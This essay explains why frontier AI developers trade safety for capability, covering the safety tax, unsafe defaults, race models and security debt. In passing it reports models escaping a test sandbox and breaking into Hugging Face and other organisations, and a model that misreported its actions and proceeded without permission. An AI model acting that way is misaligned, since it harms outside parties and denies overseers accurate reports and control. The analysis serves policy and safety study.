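# Why AI developers put capability ahead of safety, and why unsafe defaults last

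## What is traded, and what counts as an unsafe default

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Capability work at these frontier developers makes models able to do more. Safety work, which includes research, testing, monitoring and restrictions, aims to prevent harm from a model before or after its release. Both draw on the same resources, and critics have said for years that developers put capability first too often. Some of the developers' leaders now say something similar. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry has to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

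### Four things a developer can move

The first resource traded is computing power. A chip running a monitor, a program that reads what a model is doing and raises an alarm, cannot be used at the same time to train a new model or serve customers. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing power goes to running those models, so the increase as a share of that total is smaller by an unknown amount.

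Chips taken away from a risky model do not automatically go to safety work. On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra, an unreleased model, into more secure computing environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

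Staff are the second resource. An engineer who is writing tests for dangerous behaviour can't use that time to develop a better training method. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by late November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to projects on alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), security and monitoring. At that time it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

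Developers also trade time before release, usually the time spent testing a model before launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its safety testers days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests on near-final models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Developers can also add time much earlier. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model help with research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

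The last category is limits on what the product may do. A common example is a chatbot declining a request. In the most extreme case, a developer withholds the whole product from most of its customers. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that since April 2026 Anthropic has offered Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to approved security partners.

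A single decision often uses up all of these at once. When OpenAI tightened security around its research in the summer of 2026, engineers had to rebuild computing environments, and a significant number of Astra jobs were paused until the new ones were ready. The company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

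### The safety tax

Researchers use the term safety tax, or alignment tax, for the capability, money, time or use lost by adding a safety measure to a system. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum for AI safety discussion, describes the extremes as no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, and a maximum tax, where making the system safe destroys all of its performance.

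Real cases lie in between. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, sorts them into three kinds. A performance tax makes the product worse at something. A development tax consists of researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a raw model and having an acceptably safe one. That wait was about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three, once the team could reuse its code and data.

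A performance tax converts into computing power by simple arithmetic. Suppose the safer model does slightly worse at some task, and that letting it try twice and keeping the better answer restores the old score. It now needs double the computation for each answer, a tax of 100%. If it needs four tries, but only on one task in ten, the three extra tries add 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which counts the first try as well.)

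Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch suppliers. But he also saw that a developer with no rivals would dislike the tax, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and every day of delay means lost sales. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of safety training at the earliest stage of a model's development, applies the same reasoning when it advises researchers to design safety techniques that fit into existing training methods, because developers more readily adopt techniques that are simple to add and reduce capability only slightly.

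The tax can be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to raw models of similar size. Leike counted that training as alignment work, but it also made a better product. Whether such work is counted as safety or capability can greatly change a comparison of spending on the two.

### Defaults, and who pays for them

An unsafe default is a risky setting or practice that applies unless someone decides otherwise. Under OpenAI's rule of August 2026, staff have 30 minutes after a monitor raises an alarm to establish that it is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the run. The default would be unsafe if the run instead continued until somebody proved the alarm genuine, even with the same model, monitor and staff.

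Such defaults seldom look like decisions. According to Help Net Security, before August OpenAI monitored high-risk internal deployments and frontier training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. A model using tools in another internal job could run unmonitored without anyone having weighed that job's risk.

A possible example from another company is the Chinese developer DeepSeek's release of its v3.2 model in December 2025. The accompanying documentation did not mention any safety testing before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* acknowledged that DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. Either way, DeepSeek released the model without first publishing any safety results, and it could not recall the model because anyone could download it.

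Developers have tried to change some of these defaults by writing safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing their own models and responding when a model reaches a danger threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it. On paper, the default is to withhold a dangerous model unless someone makes the case for releasing it. But OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework, and the company can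 rewrite the document, as it said in August 2026 it was doing.

An unsafe default can harm people who had no part in choosing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, while being tested for hacking skills, had escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI built the sandbox. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and Bengio and colleagues list harm to third parties among the reasons companies may invest too little in prevention.

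The breach also happened during internal use, which means running a model inside the company, before or without public release. Internal use covers two categories in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026): research, where staff train and test models in sandboxes, and internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work. Internal use matters because the strongest models exist inside companies first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected developers to use these models for AI research, where being ahead helps a company get further ahead, and perhaps to keep some of them in-house permanently.

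### What users notice and what they do not

Customers can judge some kinds of safety. They notice when a model invents a fact, leaks a private conversation or refuses a reasonable request, and they can switch to another developer. But they cannot judge how a model behaves during internal use, or how likely it is to contribute to a rare catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If a developer halved a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, customers would notice no difference in the product.

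*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that once a model is public, outsiders find problems and companies often respond with improvements, whereas internal use doesn't produce this feedback. Most legal duties also begin at release. Two incidents in 2026, both listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, support this. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities, and Google disclosed it in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked. Anthropic learned that Claude had hacked three organisations when its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs. People choosing between chatbots in June could not have taken either incident into account.

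Customers may not reward a safety measure even when they can see it. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Two rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted. Leike, who gives this example, warns that the products also differed in other ways, so it is weak evidence that the restrictions caused the gap. Still, it shows how restrictions that customers notice might put a company at a disadvantage.

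A flaw that is obvious in one setting can also go unnoticed in another. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and that it continued with tasks without asking permission (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as an ordinary product judgement, made because users would not have liked the model. Paying customers would probably have noticed this behaviour and complained, but it might go unseen for months in a model working inside a company's research systems.

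### Three claims that need different evidence

Complaints about AI developers tend to treat three claims as one: that there is a trade-off between capability and safety, that developers choose the wrong balance, and that they won't correct it until something outside the company forces them to. Someone could accept the first claim but think developers have the balance about right, or accept the first two but expect developers to correct it without outside pressure.

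Whether a trade-off exists is the easiest question to test, because researchers can compare the same system with and without the safety measure. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, cites experiments in which training on human feedback lowered scores on reasoning tests, though he adds that the tax has no mathematical definition, which makes results hard to compare. The loss can be small. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, confined safety training to the few fragments of a model's output that bear on safety. Using only 100 harmful examples, they report strong results on seven safety benchmarks with minimal loss on five tests of general ability. More efficient training does not, however, shorten the weeks that research jobs spend waiting for a secure environment, and OpenAI says that its new safety requirements slow its releases. There is therefore good evidence that safety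 measures slow development, while their effect on model performance depends heavily on the method.

Judging that developers strike the wrong balance requires a standard for the right one, and critics use different standards. A choice can be right for OpenAI's investors and wrong for Hugging Face. It can also be wrong by the developers' own standards, if each would prefer to go slower under a rule that bound all its competitors too. The relevant evidence is how much harm a given safety measure prevents, what the developer gives up for it, and what losses fall on outsiders. The share of resources devoted to safety cannot settle the matter alone, because 5% of a company's computing power might be ample or far too little, depending on the size of the danger. The estimates that would settle it are scarce. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well current risk management works in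 practice. They also noted that safety frameworks, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Without such a limit, it is hard to measure how far a developer falls short.

The claim that bad choices persist is about history, so the evidence is mostly about when and why a practice changed, including whether it changed before or after someone was hurt. Even well-documented cases can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the August 2026 statement that announced the wider monitoring, cites both the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking ability. The breach harmed an outsider, while the signs about Astra came from OpenAI's own tests under its own framework, with no victim or regulator involved. Anthropic's six-week delay is also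 ambiguous. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, but it followed four months of disclosed break-ins by AI models, so Anthropic may have been responding to a rival's accident.

Public cases also overstate how often harm leads to change, because outsiders usually hear about an internal practice when it has failed, not when it has been quietly fixed. The most informative cases are those where a developer knew a practice was risky and could have changed it, but left it alone until an accident happened or a law required the change.

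The main positions differ on these claims. Some critics hold that a developer who bears the safety tax alone loses ground to competitors, and others say that developers put off safety work and let the gaps build up like debt. On the other side, some argue that the benefits of safety make up for what developers give up to get it, while others accept that there is a tradeoff but argue that moving fast is still the better choice.

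## The case that competition rewards cutting safety

A small game with invented numbers shows how competition can lead developers to cut safety even when they all dislike the result.

Two frontier developers, labs A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or to go fast by skipping some safety work. If both choose the same pace, each wins half the time. A fast lab beats a careful one 75% of the time. A disaster caused by either lab destroys the prize. The probability of a disaster is 4% if neither lab is fast, 8% if one is, and 12% if both are.

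A lab's expected payoff is the chance of no disaster times its chance of winning times 100. Two careful labs get 0.96 × 0.5 × 100 = 48 each. If only lab A is fast, it gets 0.92 × 0.75 × 100 = 69 and lab B gets 0.92 × 0.25 × 100 = 23. Two fast labs get 0.88 × 0.5 × 100 = 44 each.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 48, B 48 | A 23, B 69 |
| **A is fast** | A 69, B 23 | A 44, B 44 |

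Going fast is better for A whatever B does. It gets A 69 instead of 48 if B is careful, and 44 instead of 23 if B is fast. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and each ends up with 4 less than if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither lab can fix it alone, because a lab that slows down while its rival stays fast drops from 44 to 23. The unsafe default of going fast therefore lasts, even though both labs would prefer that both were careful.

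Learning that the danger is greater may not change the default either. Suppose an accident convinces both labs that every risk is twice as high as they thought: 8%, 16% and 24%. Going fast is still better, by 63 to 46 against a careful rival and by 38 to 21 against a fast one. The risks would have to rise above 25%, 50% and 75% before being careful became the better choice.

So far the game includes only the two labs. Suppose a disaster also causes outsiders a loss of 1,000. When A alone goes fast, A gains 21, B loses 25, and the outsiders' expected loss doubles from 40 to 80. A considers only its own gain when it decides. If both labs go fast instead of being careful, their combined earnings fall from 96 to 88 and the outsiders' expected loss triples from 40 to 120.

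The contest for the prize and the externality, which is the harm to outsiders, are separate problems. The contest hurts the labs, so they would gain from a common rule that ended it. They do not bear the harm to outsiders, so a rule they wrote for their own benefit would not address it.

### How much safety a racing team gives up

Real developers choose among many degrees of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, and much of the later work on AI races builds on it. In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and the team picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

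When μ is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The other important quantity is enmity, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. It is easiest to find when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and more of those wins now end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the equilibrium is full safety.

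With μ = 1, maximum enmity and two teams, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the enmity between the two teams is halved, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. This sensitivity is a reason to trust the direction of these results more than their size, since nobody knows how to put a number on the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic.

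Armstrong and colleagues also found that information increases the risk. In the example with two bitter rivals, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, or if everyone's capability is public. A team that learns it is weak has few ways to compete other than taking more risk, and two teams that learn they are evenly matched both cut back on safety.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), traces that second result to two extreme assumptions: that the slightest lead wins the race outright, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a small lead only improves a team's odds, public information can make the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. Whether published test scores make a race safer or more dangerous therefore depends on how much a small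 lead improves a team's odds of winning.

### More competitors, and racing at a loss

Adding teams usually raises the danger in the 2013 model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling how firms divide scarce resources. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

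The stranger result is that beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. The two-lab game can reproduce this if a disaster also costs each lab 500 of its own, say an existing business. Two careful labs now expect 28 each. A lab that goes fast alone expects 29 and leaves its careful rival with −17, and two fast labs expect −16 each. Going fast is still better by 1 whatever the rival does, so both race and both expect to lose money. Quitting would be worse. If the remaining fast lab still posed the 8% risk on its own, the lab that quit would expect −40, with no chance of the prize to offset this.

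Dziuda likewise argues in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so the firm may as well try to win. This would explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. They also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that applied to every firm would relieve competitive pressure that none can escape alone.

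In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few developers. Counting companies isn't enough to tell whether the industry is above or below the critical number, because that also depends on how likely and how bad each firm expects a catastrophe to be.

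In a bleaker version of the argument, the prospect of catastrophe doesn't affect the decision at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which both sides bear the loss from a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The loss cancels when each side compares its options, which leaves only the fear of coming second. In the two-lab game, the loss still counts, because a lab's own decision to go fast adds four percentage points of risk. A private loss above 525 would therefore make being careful the better choice. The loss cancels completely only for a lab that believes its own restraint would make no difference to the danger, as some developers plausibly do.

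### Launching early, and waiting for a rival to go first

Developers can also cut safety by releasing a finished product too soon. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms whose AI products may turn out to be unsafe. Each firm can launch now, or test for one period and then launch. A launch reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe product after one period of harm. A firm that launches first keeps more than half the market when its rival follows, because data from its users improve the product and customers find it costly to switch.

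How much more than half turns out to be decisive. Take an invented case that uses their formulas:

- A safe product earns 1 per period, which the firms split if both are selling.
- There is a 10% chance that the products are unsafe. An unsafe launch costs 10 in liability, again split if both launch.
- Either both products have the flaw or neither does, and a period of testing always finds it.

Launching now is worth 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 in the first period, so the firms do best if both wait, which gives them 0.45 each. But if the first mover keeps 65% of the market, a firm that launches alone expects 0.485, more than it gets if both wait. Both firms therefore launch untested products and get 0.40 each.

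If the first mover keeps only 60%, a firm that launches early alone gets 0.44, slightly less than it would by waiting. But if its rival launches, a firm gets 0.40 by launching too and 0.36 by waiting. It is therefore stable for both firms to launch or for both to wait, and they may race purely because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute such a race to fear of missing out. If the first mover keeps only 55%, both firms wait.

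Such a race is more likely because AI products are similar. Most developers use similar methods, so if one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too. Each firm should therefore expect to face a competitor later, which makes being first more valuable.

The same model also allows the opposite failure, in which firms wait too long to launch. When testing is unreliable and the products are alike, the best test available is a rival's launch. Each firm would like the other to go first, and sometimes neither launches even though their combined profits would be higher if both did. This is a failure when measured by the firms' profits, but people who would bear harm that the firms don't pay for may prefer the delay.

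These results assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. That is realistic for a chatbot that runs on a company's own computers, but not for a model that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's v3.2, or for a break-in during internal testing, which happens before there is any launch to postpone.

According to Choi and colleagues, the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in 2025, also argued that pressure to outpace competitors can lead companies to devote less time and fewer resources to risk. It added that governments may do the same when they fear for their country's competitiveness. The 2026 edition discusses harm to third parties, which is the other half of the market failure in the two-lab game.

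### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate those halves and quantify each. Gan models three labs passing through a "takeoff period", which runs from the first model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety work, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it.

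The main comparison is between labs that each choose their own pace and labs under a common rule that sets one pace for all to maximise their joint profit. Labs finish in 18 months when they choose their own pace and in 69 months under the common rule.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
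| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The gap arises because a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes much more danger than the common rule requires. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.25% a month, to make up for receiving profits later. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, so it requires three times as much, 0.75%. It requires another 7.5 percentage points because a month's delay shifts some of its chance of winning to its rivals. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

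In the two-lab game, too, labs cut safety because going fast raises their chance of winning. If each lab won half the time regardless of speed, a lab that went fast alone would get 46 instead of 48, so both would be careful.

The contest between labs and the externality (labs not counting all the danger they add) multiply each other, so the share of the danger caused by the contest depends on which is removed first. By one of Gan's figures, ending the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the labs already count all the danger they add, ending the contest closes only the last 39%. The average over both orders is 65%. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the externality becomes the larger part.

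Gan states that the 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, and set the strength of competition at whatever level would make racing labs choose it. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain why labs hurry, but it cannot show that competition is the reason. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no level of competition makes labs settle on a 50% share.

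The most important assumption is that safety researchers learn something useful every month. If they learned nothing from the extra time, a slower takeoff would only mean more months of exposure to dangerous models, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. Anyone who thinks safety research can make real progress only by studying more capable models should therefore give the 69 months little weight.

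Policies that raise safety spending without limiting speed lose some of their benefit when labs respond to them. If labs learned 25% more from safety research each month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace. But because moving fast is less dangerous in a safer race, the labs would speed up, and the chance would fall only to 66%. For the same reason, Gan expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

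### When rivals hold back

The two-lab game allows only one move, but real developers watch one another for years and can change pace at any time, so they can punish a rival that stops cooperating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that continuously adjust their speed while a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

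In their model, the outcome depends on how dangerous it is for capability to get ahead of safety. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the two strategies. When it is high, restraint is the only one, and the leader stops at a level of risk it finds acceptable and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, the same two firms might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. The prisoner's dilemma therefore describes only some of these cases.

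But "low" and "high" here are relative to the firms' own profits. Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 4% a year and that keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 2%. Two firms level with each other and with the threshold would then do better by racing together unless this exposed them to a yearly disaster rate above about 2%. A rate of 1% would not slow them, even though the public might find it intolerable. Competition would therefore reward speed when the danger is serious for outsiders but tolerable for shareholders.

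Secrecy weakens restraint. If a firm can hide a new model for some time before releasing it, it can build a longer lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh take this as a reason for openness about internal capabilities. The 2013 finding that information is dangerous came from a different setup, in which teams learn how close the race is before they make their only choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information lets a firm notice that its rival has sped up, and respond.

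*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma more directly. It argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, partly because the gains are smaller than they look and partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second point applies to the two-lab game. If B always copied A's pace, A would get 48 by being careful and 44 by racing, so it would be careful. But with the game's numbers, being careful is better for A only if A thinks there is more than a 92% chance that B will match its choice.

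Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a rival would slow down if one lab convincingly committed to doing so, and they expect that everyone can gain from this. Rivals respond less in Gan's model. When one lab cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, its rivals only come down to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule at the same pace would bring. If the prize is smaller, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

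The events of 2026 count against the simplest version of the theory. In the two-lab game nobody ever slows down alone, yet OpenAI paused work on Astra and Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. These events count less against the fuller models, in which a short delay barely lowers a lab's chance of winning. At the contest strength that Gan fitted, a lab that finishes six weeks after two evenly matched rivals still wins the prize about 31% of the time, instead of 33%, a loss it can accept even in the middle of a race. A year's delay, which lowers its chance to about 17%, would be a much better test of whether competition keeps labs from slowing down.

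### What people do in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play rival technology companies in a race for money. In each round, a Safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

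The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 units at stake in a round. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the highest ceiling, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 90% chance of losing everything.

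The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered before collecting it. They expected more Safe choices under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, but participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, also did not predict how they played. In the group with a 10% ceiling, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. These shares come from the regressions, which covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

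They instead found patterns in exploratory analysis, which they did after seeing the main results. The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so, in a regression that also accounted for race position and the player's own last move. Even this result is less solid than it sounds, because in another regression, which gave each pair its own baseline, the estimate was less than half as large as in the comparable regression without baselines and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

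The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. Among players in pairs where both had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. The result was statistically significant in one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

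The experiment also tests less of the theory than its subject suggests. Every participant had a rival, so there was no group without competition for comparison. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no externality. Participants were recruited through a survey platform, not from the management of technology companies, and 44% were from South Africa. The experiment does show that many people will accept a large private risk to win a race. If the imitation result is replicated, it would support the idea that one careless competitor can make others careless.

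### Why the prize is large now

In the basic two-lab game, the size of the prize doesn't affect the labs' choice, because doubling it doubles every payoff and going fast is still the better option. The size matters once a disaster would also cause the labs a private loss. A loss above 525 was enough to make them careful when the prize was 100, but it would have to exceed 1,050 if the prize were 200. Competition therefore becomes more dangerous when the prize grows faster than what a developer stands to lose in a disaster.

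Investors are counting on very large returns from AI. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. Investors who wanted a return of 10% a year on that sum would need $700 billion in annual profit before recovering any of the original money, which in effect sets a revenue target for the companies. The spending also gives a developer more to lose if it falls behind, because it must pay for the data centres it has committed to whether or not its models attract customers.

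Stock listings add a second kind of pressure. When Mills wrote in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions, and they faced pressure to keep producing better models to justify the price. They also had to keep customers from switching to cheaper models that anyone can download. Anthropic listed in November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press.

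A high valuation could make a company more careful, since its owners have more to lose. If Anthropic would keep most of its value after falling to third place, its valuation works like the existing business in the game and favours caution. But if the valuation mainly reflects a hope of staying ahead, it is part of the prize and encourages risk-taking. The pressure Mills describes suggests that it mainly reflects this hope, at least for now.

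A company also cannot lose more than everything it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of liability insurance for AI developers, argues that for many firms the most salient threat to survival is falling behind competitors, while catastrophic liability is rare and uncertain. Losing to a rival next year and causing a disaster could both end the company. If losing to a rival is far more likely, managers who care only about the company's survival will work mostly on preventing that loss, however much worse a disaster would be for everyone else.

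All this makes investor pressure a plausible cause of haste, but the direct evidence is thin. Mills relies on industry insiders and critics, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who left over safety concerns. The article gives no instance of an investor asking a developer to shorten a test, or of a developer shortening one to meet a revenue goal. Board papers or internal emails could settle the question.

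### What the models take for granted

These models all assume some conflict between safety and speed, but in different ways. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team loses exactly one unit of performance for each unit of safety it adds. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give each firm a budget to divide between safety and speed. Choi and colleagues leave out safety spending, so the only drawback of taking care is a later launch. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a firm can wait for it but cannot speed it up.

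None of these assumptions comes from developers' records, and they fit some real safety work better than others. A new secure computing environment takes weeks away from research, as OpenAI found with Astra. But the training that produced InstructGPT made the product both safer and more popular, which could not happen if every unit of safety required giving up a unit of performance.

But the conclusion can hold even if the conflict is much weaker. In the two-lab game, a fast lab beats a careful one 75% of the time, but going fast remains the better choice as long as that figure is above roughly 52%. An edge that small would be invisible in practice, because frontier developers release only a few major models a year, and each differs from its rivals in price, quality and marketing as well as in safety. The comparison of DALL·E 2 with its less restricted competitors has this problem. So the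 lack of a clear commercial penalty for being careful is poor evidence that the pressure is absent.

It is equally poor evidence that the pressure exists. If careful labs win half the time or more, perhaps because customers trust them, the dilemma disappears. The argument depends entirely on whether the true figure is above or below 52%, and the models cannot settle that because they take the figure as an input.

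Three measurements would help most: how much a month's lead adds to a developer's chance of winning, how much danger a month of safety work removes, and how far rivals slow down when one developer does. The papers discussed here assume these values or derive them from other assumptions. The danger is the hardest to measure because the disasters in question have not happened. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so acting early may lock in measures that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed. A developer in a race has the same problem, and it also loses ground to rivals if it pauses to wait for evidence.

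In the simplest models, the choice between careful and fast is also a single decision. In the two-lab game, a lab that skips safety work today could be careful in the next round with no added difficulty. In real systems, the effects of earlier shortcuts persist. If the missing work becomes harder to do later, a lab that meant to go fast only once may find it too difficult to slow down.

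## The case that deferred safety work builds up like security debt

Software engineers use the term technical debt for work that gets harder the longer a team puts it off. *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*, the programmer Ward Cunningham's list of his own work, traces the metaphor to his 1992 report on WyCash, a program for managing financial portfolios. A team that ships untidy code gets its program to customers sooner, which is like borrowing money. Until the team tidies the code, every later change takes longer, and that extra time is the interest. Cunningham thought a little of this debt was useful as long as the team repaid it promptly.

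The race models can explain why a developer skips safety work once, but not why it still hasn't done the work later, when it has a comfortable lead or more money. The work may have become more expensive in the meantime, which could explain why the developer keeps putting it off.

### Known flaws that stay open

Security specialists apply the metaphor to weaknesses that an attacker could use. SAFECode's *Practical Security Stories and Security Tasks for Agile Development Environments* (2012), a guide from a software industry group, suggested using "security debt" to decide which tasks programmers should do first. Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing software flaws, uses the term for known flaws that have stayed open for more than a year. According to its *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), 82% of organisations have such flaws, up from 74% in 2025 and from the 71% reported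 in Veracode (2024). The share with critical debt, meaning severe old flaws that attackers are likely to exploit, rose from 50% to 60% in the past year.

The 82% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because an organisation counts even if only one of its applications has a year-old flaw, and an organisation that scans more of its software will find more flaws. Veracode also has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem. Among individual applications, 49% have security debt, and the share with any high-severity flaw fell from 56% to 51%.

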